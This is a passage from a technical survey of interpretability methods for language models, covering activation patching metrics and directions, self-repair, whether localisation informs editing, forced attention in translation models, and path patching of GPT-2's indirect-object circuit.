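A swap reveals only the components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people, but it misses any that only register that the answer is a country, because this is true of both. For the pronoun sentence, the choice might look like this:

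| Change to the sentence | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| "available" becomes "successful" | Which man the cue points to |
| "George" becomes "Peter" | The name of the man Paul called |
| "Paul" and "George" change places | Which name belongs to the caller and which to the person called |

The three experiments could each find a different "coreference layer". For example, if an experiment replaces "George" with "Peter", restoring the embedding of "George" brings back the right answer before the model has resolved the coreference.

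Zhang and Nanda measured this effect in the sentences about John and Mary. When they altered the second "John", each combination of method and metric detected at most one of the three heads that copy the name. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every combination detected all three.

### Logit difference or probability

Many studies measure the effect of a patch by the probability of the right answer. Components add vectors to the residual stream and so tend to change the logits by fixed amounts, but the same change in logits can shift the probability by very different amounts. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between George and Paul, and consider only the probabilities of those two names. If the difference was −1, the head raises the probability of George from 27% to 73%. If it was 5, the head raises it from 99.3% to 99.9%. The first increase is about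 80 times as large as the second.

In the restoration example, the clean, corrupted and patched runs give George probabilities of 88%, 27% and 80%. A score computed from these is 0.87 instead of 0.8. The gap is small here, but Zhang and Nanda found much larger ones. In the factual prompts, they divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
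|---|---|---|
| Swapped word | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the test uses noise, the metric even determines which position ranks first. A study of pronouns could have the same problem when it compares the positions of the names with that of the pronoun.

Measuring effects by probability can also make it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the task with John and Mary. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, so it was detected with the logit difference but not with probability.

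The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch merely damages the model's computation. If a patch disrupts the corrupted run so badly that the model no longer prefers either name, the difference rises from −1 to 0, for a score of 1/3, even though the patch contained no information about George. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits of the two answers separately to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell. They also suggest computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They advise against using accuracy as the metric for exploration, because it gives all the credit to whichever component happens to change the model's answer.

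Yamakoshi and colleagues measured effects in ALBERT as odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, which avoids the distortions of measuring probability directly. An intervention could still score highly just by damaging the model's computation, but this is unlikely because synonym swaps had no significant effect.

### One layer or a window

In their work on facts, Meng and colleagues restored up to ten neighbouring MLP layers at once, so "layer 15" in such an experiment means a window centred on layer 15. Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of layers with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. They tested GPT-2 XL, corrupting the input with noise and measuring effects by probability, as in the original work. Windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

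They suggest two reasons. Several layers may have to work together to produce an effect, or a window may prevent corrupted information from entering between the restored layers. Either way, the peak is an effect of the whole window. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

The problem is worse in a small model. A five-layer window in a 12-layer encoder spans nearly half the network, so a peak at layer 7 would mean that something between layers 5 and 9 matters. The effects in the ALBERT experiment can't be attributed to a single layer either, because it swapped attention outputs over all layers up to a given one.

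### Restoring the right activation or inserting a wrong one

So far the patches have gone from the clean run into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching the other way, which they call noising, tests whether the activation is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give completely different results.

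Suppose two attention heads, A and B, carry information from "available" to the end of the prompt. The clean difference is again 2 and the corrupted one −1. The table gives the difference after the researcher patches only one of the heads.

| How the heads combine | Wrong activation in the clean run | Right activation in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 2 (no effect) | 2 (full effect) |
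| Both heads are needed | −1 (full effect) | −1 (no effect) |
| Each head adds half | 0.5 (half the effect) | 0.5 (half the effect) |

If either head A or head B is enough, inserting a wrong activation into one of them does nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. If both are needed, each seems to account for the whole effect, and their measured effects add up to 200%. Restoring the right activation reverses this pattern. Running both tests would distinguish the three arrangements, and patching A and B together would confirm the result. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair would take a lot of compute.

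In the ALBERT experiment, neither sentence in a minimal pair was the corrupted one, since "available" and "successful" are both natural and have different right answers. If George is treated as the right answer, putting a "successful" activation into the "available" run inserts a wrong activation, and the opposite patch restores a right one. Yamakoshi and colleagues averaged the two directions, and in the toy example the average effect is 1.5 for all three arrangements. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a redundant head from an indispensable one or from one of two equal contributors. Reporting the directions separately would distinguish them. Even then, a redundant head could show no effect in either direction, for instance if three heads carry the answer and the model follows the majority.

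The direction of patching affects which layers the test finds, as well as which heads. Restoring a vector late in the network also restores everything that earlier components contributed to it. Several earlier components that were needed may each fail the same test, because none is sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring one cross-section of the circuit is enough to recover the answer, but the whole circuit must stay intact to keep it.

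They suggest patching whole vectors first, then smaller components, and finally using path patching to test which components affect each other. To confirm a proposed circuit, one should use a wide variety of sentences, insert wrong activations everywhere outside the circuit, and check that the model still gives the right answer. This test can't rule out other circuits that would also pass.

### Later layers that compensate

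The toy heads are fixed, but later layers in a real model can respond to a patch. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output from another prompt. They then compared each remaining layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's original answer before and after the change.

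In one example, the researchers replaced the attention output of layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less once the attention output supporting that answer was replaced. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout did not cause this self-repair.

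If $d$ is a component's direct contribution and $c$ the fraction that later layers replace, the observed loss is

$$\text{observed loss} = d\,(1 - c)$$

Suppose head A adds 3 to George's logit and head B adds 1.2. If A is disabled, later layers replace 70% of its contribution, but they replace none of B's. Disabling A therefore lowers the logit by 0.9 and disabling B lowers it by 1.2, so B seems more important although A contributes more than twice as much. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may well be the ones with the best backup. Self-repair can also make a layer seem more important than it normally is. Layer 20 is important after the change to layer 18, but it was less important in the normal run.

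It's unclear how far the 70% figure applies to pronouns. The replacement activations in this study mostly lacked support for the right answer, whereas one from the "successful" sentence would support Paul. Later layers might respond differently to that kind of replacement.

Layers can also counteract each other in an unmodified model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. When the researchers altered one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction.

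In Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens with the most corrections included numbers, punctuation, "I" and "you". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend more on context, so third-person pronouns are likely to have many corrections too. If layer 9 adds a vector that favours George and layer 10 removes part of it, a test of layer 9's output will exaggerate how much of that information later layers receive. A patch of the residual stream after layer 10 would include the correction. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so how a layer's output relates to its lasting effect in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

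### Does finding a layer tell you where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a located layer is the best place to change the model's behaviour, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used the noise method to measure how strongly each layer restored each fact. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They made the edit at nine layers and compared its success with the restoration score for the same fact and layer.

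At layer 6, which the method usually uses, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the restoration score raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the restoration score to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and the restoration score still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the clearest links between the restoration score and editing success appeared when the edit closely resembled the noise test,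 with noise on the subject and the right answer as the target.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can override what is stored. They conclude that the noise test finds where information about the fact is during normal processing, while the edit finds where an intervention can change the output.

Later work supports this distinction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit like ROME's can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, whether or not the fact is stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for edits that would make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully. A standard edit worked far better at 16 heads chosen with probes than at 16 random heads, but when they trained the best possible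 edit for each set, the random heads did about as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation, but only by some methods. They agree that methods based on effects on the output are often a poor guide to where to edit. In their view, these methods tend to find the components that extract and format an answer. They instead looked for the MLP layers that supply the fact, for example by finding where a probe for an athlete's sport suddenly becomes more accurate. After editing models to give false sports for athletes, they retrained them on half of the true answers and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers came back when output-based methods had guided the edit, compared with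 about 20% when the edit had targeted the layers that supply the fact.

These results contradict those of Hase and colleagues less than they seem to. ROME's success score measured whether the edit worked on the original prompt, whereas Guo and colleagues found that good localisation helped mainly when they asked about the fact in another format or tried to restore it.

Coreference differs from these facts because the model has to work out from the sentence that "he" is George, rather than retrieve this from its weights. The weights may store general knowledge, such as that the person receiving a call has to be free. The layers that supply this knowledge may differ from those that carry "George" to the end of the prompt, and patching that measures only the output may favour the layers that carry the name. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that activation patching in general finds where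 a signal begins to affect the behaviour, including places that only route or collect the signal.

If patching points to layer 9, for example, someone who wants to correct a model's pronoun errors should compare an edit at that layer with equally well-trained edits at other layers, including randomly chosen ones, and test each on new wordings. If the layer 9 edit works, it is useful, but its success is weak evidence that the model resolves pronouns there.

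### Does a later layer mean a later step?

A profile such as ALBERT's, in which the cue matters in earlier layers and the names matter in later layers, can be read as a sequence of reasoning steps in which the model processes "available", infers who must be free, and then selects George. This reading assumes that the steps occur in the same order as the layers.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on questions with two to four steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, one would first find France (the bridge) and then Paris (the answer). If a model works in this order, France should become readable at an earlier layer than Paris.

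They read each activation by inserting it into a separate prompt in place of a word and checking which entity the model then described. They looked for the first bridge at the last token of the question's subject and for the answer at the last token of the question. They used only questions the model answered correctly. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each became readable, with no filtering of the model's descriptions.

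| Model | Steps | First bridge | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On average, the answer becomes readable in an earlier layer than the bridge entity only for four-step questions in Llama 3. Filtering out less relevant descriptions shrank this gap from 1.37 layers to 0.78 or 0.17, depending on the filter. Individual questions provide stronger evidence. Of the questions where both entities were readable in Llama 3, the answer came first in 37.2% of those with two steps, 46.0% of those with three and 69.8% of those with four.

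Liu and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions from early layers are noisy and can mention common countries or cities by chance, so a correct answer that is readable early could also be there by chance. They therefore also inserted corrupted activations into the clean run. In GPT-J, inserting them in the early layers reduced the probability of the right answer more at the last few tokens than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. The causal evidence is therefore strongest in the model where the average order was not reversed. The test also has the drawbacks of using noise and of measuring probability.

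The study is good evidence against assuming a fixed order, but weaker evidence that models use the early answer. Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls likely answers from the context early, alongside any step-by-step computation, and that later attention layers select among these answers.

The same could happen with a pronoun. An early layer might favour George because "available" often describes people someone is trying to reach, while a slower route through the model determines who called whom. In ALBERT, the masked pronoun began to matter three layers before the names did. This fits two routes to the mask, one of which bypasses the names, at least as well as it fits a single chain of reasoning.

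Within a single run, a component can't use the output of a later layer, so if the mask's vector at layer 11 depends on the names, that information must have been at the names in an earlier layer. But the order of the layers doesn't prove that a later component used an earlier one's output. To test the connection, one could patch the names with activations from the "successful" run while holding the mask's input from the names at its original value. If the answer then stays with George, the patch's effect went through that connection. If it still moves to Paul, the names also affect the answer by some other route.

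## Sentences with several cues, and forced changes to attention, 2024

In the sentences about Paul's phone call, one word decides who "he" is. Longer texts usually contain several cues that agree with each other, and a model could rely on any of them. Two studies from 2024 looked at how models use this kind of context, and they intervened on opposite halves of the attention mechanism. A head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a researcher can change it through a value or through the weights:

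$$\text{new value at } j:\;\; \Delta\,\mathrm{head}_i = \alpha_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j) \qquad\quad \text{new weights:}\;\; \Delta\,\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,v_j$$

Changing the value at a word tests what the head copies from that word. If the head puts no attention weight on the word, the change has no effect. Changing the attention weights can show what such a head would contribute if it did attend to the word.

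### Biographies with two to six cues

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) uses Wikipedia biographies, because a biography keeps mentioning the same person. A cue in this study is a word that can reveal the person's gender. The researchers found cues with a list of words such as "he", "actress" and "king", and counted the person's first name and surname as the first two cues. They sorted the texts by number of cues, from two to six, and kept 287 test texts for each number.

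The models had to predict the last pronoun in a text. One text introduces Ron Masak as an American actor and continues "He began as a stage performer, and much of", where the next word should be "his". The cues are "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He". BERT received the whole text with the pronoun masked, while GPT-2 received only the part before the pronoun.

The researchers tested both models as published and after fine-tuning on 2,525 similar texts. Fine-tuning raised BERT's accuracy from 86.6% to 97.8% and GPT-2's from 66.7% to 77.9%. For each model, they analysed only the texts it completed correctly, so the GPT-2 results come from a smaller and possibly easier set.

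### Changing what a cue contributes

Their first measure, value zeroing, comes from Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. At one layer, the researcher sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output at the target position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

$$Z_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(h_i^{\neg j},\, h_i\big)$$

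The target position is the mask in BERT and the last token before the pronoun in GPT-2. The researcher then scales the scores to sum to 1 over all tokens. Because $h_i$ is the output of the whole layer, the score includes the effect of the MLP.

Value zeroing measures only how far the activation moves, and the movement may not affect the choice of pronoun. For this reason Amirzadeh and colleagues added a second measure, value patching, a form of activation patching. They wrote a corrupted version of each text in which every cue had the opposite gender. "Ron Masak" became "Amy Willinsky", "actor" became "actress" and "He" became "She". They patched the value vector of one token at one layer from this version into the run on the original text, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell:

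$$V_j = p(\text{his}) - p^{\neg j}(\text{his})$$

If the probability of "his" falls from 0.90 to 0.72 when the value at "He" comes from the female text, the score is 0.18.

Both measures change only the values, not the queries or keys, so the attention weights in the layer being changed stay the same. Erasing or replacing the whole vector at "He" would also change its key. The softmax would then redistribute the weight among all the other words, and the score would mix the loss of what "He" contributes with the effect of a new attention pattern. In value patching, the weights in later layers can still change, because those layers compute their queries and keys from vectors the patch has altered.

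There is some evidence that value zeroing finds words that matter. Mohebbi and colleagues tested it on BERT with sentences like "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines the form of the masked verb. They compared each word's score, combined over all layers, with how much the right verb's probability fell when they blanked out that word. The correlation was weak, at 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after, but higher than for any other method they tried.

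### The first cue in BERT and later cues in GPT-2

In BERT, the earliest cues contributed most to the vector at the mask, starting in the middle layers. Both the first and second cues contributed in the published model, but mainly the first did in the fine-tuned one. In GPT-2, later cues contributed more, starting in the early layers. Their share peaked close to the final layer, and the first cue contributed least. Fine-tuning GPT-2 shifted the contribution further toward the last cue.

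The last cue's score peaks near GPT-2's final layer, but the score is only a share of that layer's total, which is always 1. A layer that moves hardly any information can therefore give the last cue as high a score as one that moves a lot.

The value patching results matched those from value zeroing. Replacing the first cue's value reduced BERT's confidence the most, while replacing the values of later cues reduced GPT-2's the most. The exception was GPT-2 with two cues, where the first mattered more than the second. The only cues in those texts are the first name and the surname, and a surname doesn't reveal gender unless the model remembers the person from training. The corrupted texts also used the same replacement surnames for men and women. GPT-2 therefore used the first name, which was the only real gender cue in these texts.

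Amirzadeh and colleagues suspected that BERT might favour the first cue because it was a name, so they removed the surname and replaced the first name with "he" or "she". The value-zeroing pattern stayed the same in both models. It is still unclear whether BERT favours the first cue or the beginning of the text, because the first cue in a biography is usually at the beginning. Similarly, the last cue, which GPT-2 favours, is the one nearest to the missing pronoun. Later work treats a preference for recent words as a separate mechanism. Putting a few neutral sentences before the name, or after the last cue, would help separate these explanations.

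A high patching score at "He" also doesn't mean that GPT-2 relies on the word itself, because by the middle layers the vector there may contain gender information that attention has brought from "Ron" and "actor". All the cues are female in the corrupted text, so the patch swaps out this information too. In BERT the same could happen at the first name, which can receive information from everything after it. Only the first layer avoids the problem, because its value vectors depend only on the word and its position. Corrupting one cue at a time would better separate the cues' effects.

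### Agreement without a choice of antecedent

A biography is mostly about one person, so the experiment provides limited evidence about coreference. A model can complete Ron Masak's biography with "his" because the text contains male words, without linking the pronoun to anybody or having to reject a second candidate. The study is therefore mainly evidence about gender agreement, and Amirzadeh and colleagues call the task grammatical agreement in their limitations. The word list also includes "wife" and "father", which often refer to someone other than the subject of the biography.

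Holding the attention weights fixed works for a question about agreement, since the value vectors carry the gender. It would work less well for the sentences about Paul and George. In Yamakoshi and colleagues' account of ALBERT, the cue changes the keys at the two names and so changes which name the mask attends to. A test with fixed attention weights would miss that step, which may be what selects the antecedent.

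### Forcing a head to attend to the antecedent

Translation is a test where the antecedent matters more directly. To translate "it" into German, a model must choose "er", "sie" or "es" to match the gender of the German noun that "it" stands for. For example, "it" becomes "er" if it refers to a key ("der Schlüssel") in the previous sentence, and "sie" if it refers to a bag ("die Tasche").

*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) used two test sets of this kind, both drawn from film and television subtitles. ContraPro has 12,000 English-to-German examples, and in 7,075 of them the antecedent is one sentence back. The Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset has 14,000 English-to-French examples. In each example, the model scores several translations that differ only in the pronoun, and is correct if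 it scores the right one highest.

The models have an encoder for the English text and a decoder that produces the translation. Encoder heads connect English words with each other, decoder heads do the same for words of the translation, and cross-attention heads connect the translation with the English. The smaller model, OPUS-MT, has 6 layers in each half and 8 heads of each type per layer. The larger, a version of NLLB-200 with about 600 million parameters, has 12 layers in each half and 16 heads of each type per layer.

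The researchers forced one head at a time to give a fixed share $C$ of its attention to a chosen word, such as the antecedent. Suppose that word consists of the tokens in the set $A$, and let $H_{ik}$ be the head's raw score from the pronoun's position $i$ to token $k$, before the softmax. The forced attention should satisfy

$$C = \frac{|A|\,e^{\tilde H}}{|A|\,e^{\tilde H} + \sum_{k \notin A} e^{H_{ik}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde H = \log\left(\frac{C}{|A|\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \notin A} e^{H_{ik}}\right)$$

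where $\tilde H$ is the new raw score for every token in $A$. For example, if the antecedent is one token and the exponentials for all the other tokens sum to 4, a share of 0.99 requires $e^{\tilde H} = 99 \times 4 = 396$, or a raw score of about 5.98. The softmax then gives the antecedent 396/400 of the attention. The other words split the remaining 1% in their original proportions.

Mąka and colleagues set the share to 0.01, which nearly cuts the link, and to 0.99, which gives it nearly all the head's attention. They compared the resulting accuracy with that of the unmodified model and with the attention the head normally pays. This gave six groups:

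| Normally attends to the word | Accuracy falls at 0.01 | Accuracy rises at 0.99 | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The head is irrelevant here |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It helps, and could help more |
| Yes | Yes | No | It already helps as much as it can |
| Yes | No | Yes | It misses some examples, and other heads cover the rest |
| Yes | No | No | It serves some other task |
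| No | No | Yes | The model underuses it |

They disregarded losses at 0.99, which could come from taking attention away from other useful words, and gains at 0.01.

### Heads that attend without mattering

In NLLB-200, head 4 of the last encoder layer (layer 12) attends from the English pronoun to its antecedent, as a coreference head would, but changing its attention had no effect on accuracy in German or French. With French as the target language, at least three more encoder heads attended from the pronoun to its antecedent, and changing their attention had no effect either. Head 6 of decoder layer 10 hardly attended to the antecedent, but forcing it to do so raised German accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

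An unresponsive head may serve another task, but the four encoder heads in the French test could also be redundant. Only cutting all four links at once would reveal this.

The heads with the largest effects were in decoder self-attention, in layer 6 of 6 in OPUS-MT and layers 8 to 10 of 12 in NLLB-200. The strongest was head 4 in layer 6 of OPUS-MT. Cutting its attention to the antecedent lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and strengthening that attention raised accuracy by more than 5.

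This head attends to the position where the model *predicts* the antecedent. A decoder predicts each word from the position of the word before it, so the input at that position is often an article such as "die". German articles show gender, so the head may get some of its information from the article instead of the noun.

Forced attention also gives the head the location of the antecedent, which the researcher already knows. A gain at 0.99 is therefore evidence that the head can use the link between pronoun and antecedent, but not that it can find the antecedent by itself.

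### Training the located heads

Mąka and colleagues then trained four of the responsive heads in OPUS-MT to attend to the word without being forced. They updated only the parameters that produce one head's queries and keys, and trained the head to reproduce the raw scores it would have under forced attention. The 8,347 training examples came from a different dataset. The table gives the gain in accuracy on ContraPro, in percentage points, for three versions of the model. One translates single sentences, and the other two also receive one and three earlier sentences, respectively.

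| Head | Word it should attend to | Single: forced | Single: trained | One earlier: forced | One earlier: trained | Three earlier: forced | Three earlier: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, layer 6, head 4 | Antecedent (as predicted) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Decoder, layer 6, head 6 | Antecedent (as predicted) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Decoder, layer 6, head 7 | Antecedent (as input) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
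| Cross-attention, layer 5, head 1 | English pronoun | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The best result was an increase from 81.46% to 86.42% in the single-sentence model on the 2,400 examples where the pronoun and its antecedent are in the same sentence. Overall translation quality hardly changed.

With more context, training captured less of the possible gain. The strongest head kept 87% of it in the single-sentence model but only 41% with three earlier sentences. Mąka and colleagues suggest this may be because few training examples had distant antecedents, or because the vectors entering the head lack the information it needs to find them. The cross-attention head kept 84% of its gain even with three earlier sentences. It only has to locate the English "it", which requires no coreference decision, so this result supports the idea that finding the antecedent is the hard part.

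The word "it" alone doesn't indicate which German gender to use, so that head may rely on information about the antecedent that the encoder has already added to the vector at "it". If so, part of the coreference work happens before the decoder starts.

These results are more encouraging for localisation than Hase and colleagues' finding that restoration scores hardly predicted where to edit a fact. In all three versions of OPUS-MT, the head with the largest forced gain also had the largest gain from training. However, the results cover only heads that had responded to forcing. Wang and Veitch succeeded with random heads, so a fair comparison would include a few unresponsive heads trained in the same way. The researchers also chose the heads and measured the improvement on the same test set. This matters little for a gain of 5 points, but more for a gain of 1, because they had 240 combinations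 of head and word to choose from in OPUS-MT.

The benefit may be smaller in real use, because ContraPro supplies a correct translation of the earlier sentences. A working system would have to rely on its own translation, including any mistakes.

### What an attention weight is evidence of

Both studies are evidence against judging a model's use of a word from its attention weights alone. Amirzadeh and colleagues saw a random pattern when they plotted the raw weights for their biographies, but a clear one when they used value zeroing. Mohebbi and colleagues found that raw attention in BERT highlighted the decisive word less well than random scores did. One reason is that a weight doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on a comma whose value vector has length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a name whose value vector has length 2 adds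 one of length 0.2. So the BERT head that Clark and colleagues found attending to antecedents might belong to any of the four groups in the table that normally attend.

Comparing models by their attention has the same weakness. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) studied translation from English to Italian, where the word for "librarian" has a male and a female form. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the correct translation of "librarian" is "bibliotecaria", and with "he" it is "bibliotecario". The researchers counted a pair only if both translations had the right gender. In OPUS-MT, one encoder head in layer 2 stood out for attending from the profession to the pronoun, but the model got 6% of the pairs right. NLLB-200 and mBART spread this attention over more heads and got 30% and 38%.

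A year later, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on three decoders: Llama 2, TowerBase (Llama 2 with further training on translation data), and TowerInstruct (TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions). In a decoder the Italian text comes after the English, so the Italian noun can attend to the English pronoun. The table shows how much the noun attended to "she" or "her" in the two most prominent heads of layer 15.

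| Model | Attention, head 10 | Attention, head 25 | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 0.16 | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 0.16 | 36.7% |

Attention rose most between the first two models, while accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy then tripled with little further change in attention. The researchers suggest that instruction training taught the model to use a signal it already had. The comparison is imperfect because the attention figures are averages over 195 correctly translated pairs per model, while the accuracy figures cover all pairs.

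The same study includes a control that makes its attention weights more informative than most. When the models translated the *other* person in the sentence (the analyst in the example), the two heads gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04. The heads therefore seem to distinguish the pronoun's antecedent from another noun, which the biographies could not test. Like a successful probe, this is evidence only that the information is present, and Manna and colleagues describe it as correlational.

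Forcing every head is expensive in larger models, so Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used gradients to choose which heads to force. They defined a loss that is positive when the right word's probability $P_c$ does not exceed that of the likeliest wrong word, $P_w$, by at least a margin $\mu$:

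$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; \mu - P_c + P_w)$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to an attention weight estimates whether a slightly larger weight would help. Forcing the weight to 0.99 is a much bigger change, so the researchers used the gradients only to rank the heads, then forced the weights in the most promising ones. This cut the computation by more than 96%.

They applied the method to four decoders with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 50 types of ambiguity, including gender and formality. Again, how much a head normally attended to a word did not reliably predict how well the model performed. Some heads improved accuracy when forced to attend to any of several words. For those heads, a gain from attending to the antecedent is weak evidence that they normally resolve coreference, because they may pass on any useful information they receive.

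## Tracing circuits of attention heads, 2022 to 2026

Forcing a head to attend to an antecedent can show whether the head uses the link, but not which components supply the head with information or use its output. The chain of heads that Yamakoshi and colleagues proposed for ALBERT has the same gap. Path patching fills this gap by changing what one component sends to another while blocking the other routes. Researchers use it to assemble circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour.

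*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching in a study of GPT-2 small. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Zhang and Nanda later used the same kind of sentence to compare noise with word swaps. The example has no pronoun to resolve, and a model can find the answer by detecting that "John" occurs twice and choosing the other name. The source text replaces "Mary", "John" and "John" with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and there is no right answer.

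### Path patching step by step

Suppose a researcher suspects that head A affects the answer by changing the query of a later head, B. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source text and store A's output.
2. Run it on the base text and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the base text again with A's output from step 1, but hold all the other heads at their outputs from step 2. Record the query that B would now compute.
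4. Run it on the base text once more, with A back to normal and B using the query from step 3. Let everything after B respond, and measure the logit difference.

In ordinary activation patching, every component after A can respond to the change and pass it on. In step 3, the other heads can't respond, so B's query changes only because of what A adds to the residual stream. To measure A's direct effect on the answer, the researcher reads the logits in step 3 and skips step 4.

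Let $a$ be A's output and $b(a)$ the output that B produces in response. Let $D(a, b)$ be the logit difference when A's direct route to the output carries $a$ and B outputs $b$. If these are the only two routes, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= D(a_{\text{base}}, b(a_{\text{base}})) - D(a_{\text{source}}, b(a_{\text{source}})) \\
\text{direct effect} &= D(a_{\text{base}}, b(a_{\text{base}})) - D(a_{\text{source}}, b(a_{\text{base}})) \\
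\text{effect through B} &= D(a_{\text{base}}, b(a_{\text{base}})) - D(a_{\text{base}}, b(a_{\text{source}}))
\end{aligned}$$

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.0 on the base text. Activation patching of A lowers it to 1.0, patching the direct route lowers it to 2.9, and patching the route through B lowers it to 1.2. A therefore acts mainly by changing B. Of A's total effect of 2.0, 1.8 goes through B, 0.1 is direct, and the remaining 0.1 is an interaction between the two routes.

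In path patching, a head's direct effect is the part of its effect that bypasses the other heads. Wang and colleagues also let a direct route pass through MLPs, so a large direct effect may depend on what a later MLP does with the head's output. Vig and colleagues used the term differently in their 2020 work on gender bias, where it meant the part of a text edit's effect that bypassed a head.

### The indirect-object circuit

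On this task, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching each head's direct path to the logits at the last token. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, counted from 0, then head number) greatly lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally shift the output towards the wrong name.

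The first three heads attend strongly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, the researchers took the vector at a name after the first MLP, applied each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test is better evidence of a head's function than an attention pattern alone.

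They then looked for the heads that make these three attend to "Mary". In a decoder, the key at "Mary" can't contain information about the second "John", which comes later. They therefore patched routes into the query at the last token and found four heads that reduce the attention paid to "John". Continuing backwards, they arrived at 26 heads of seven types, including these:

| Position | Heads | Proposed job |
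|---|---|---|
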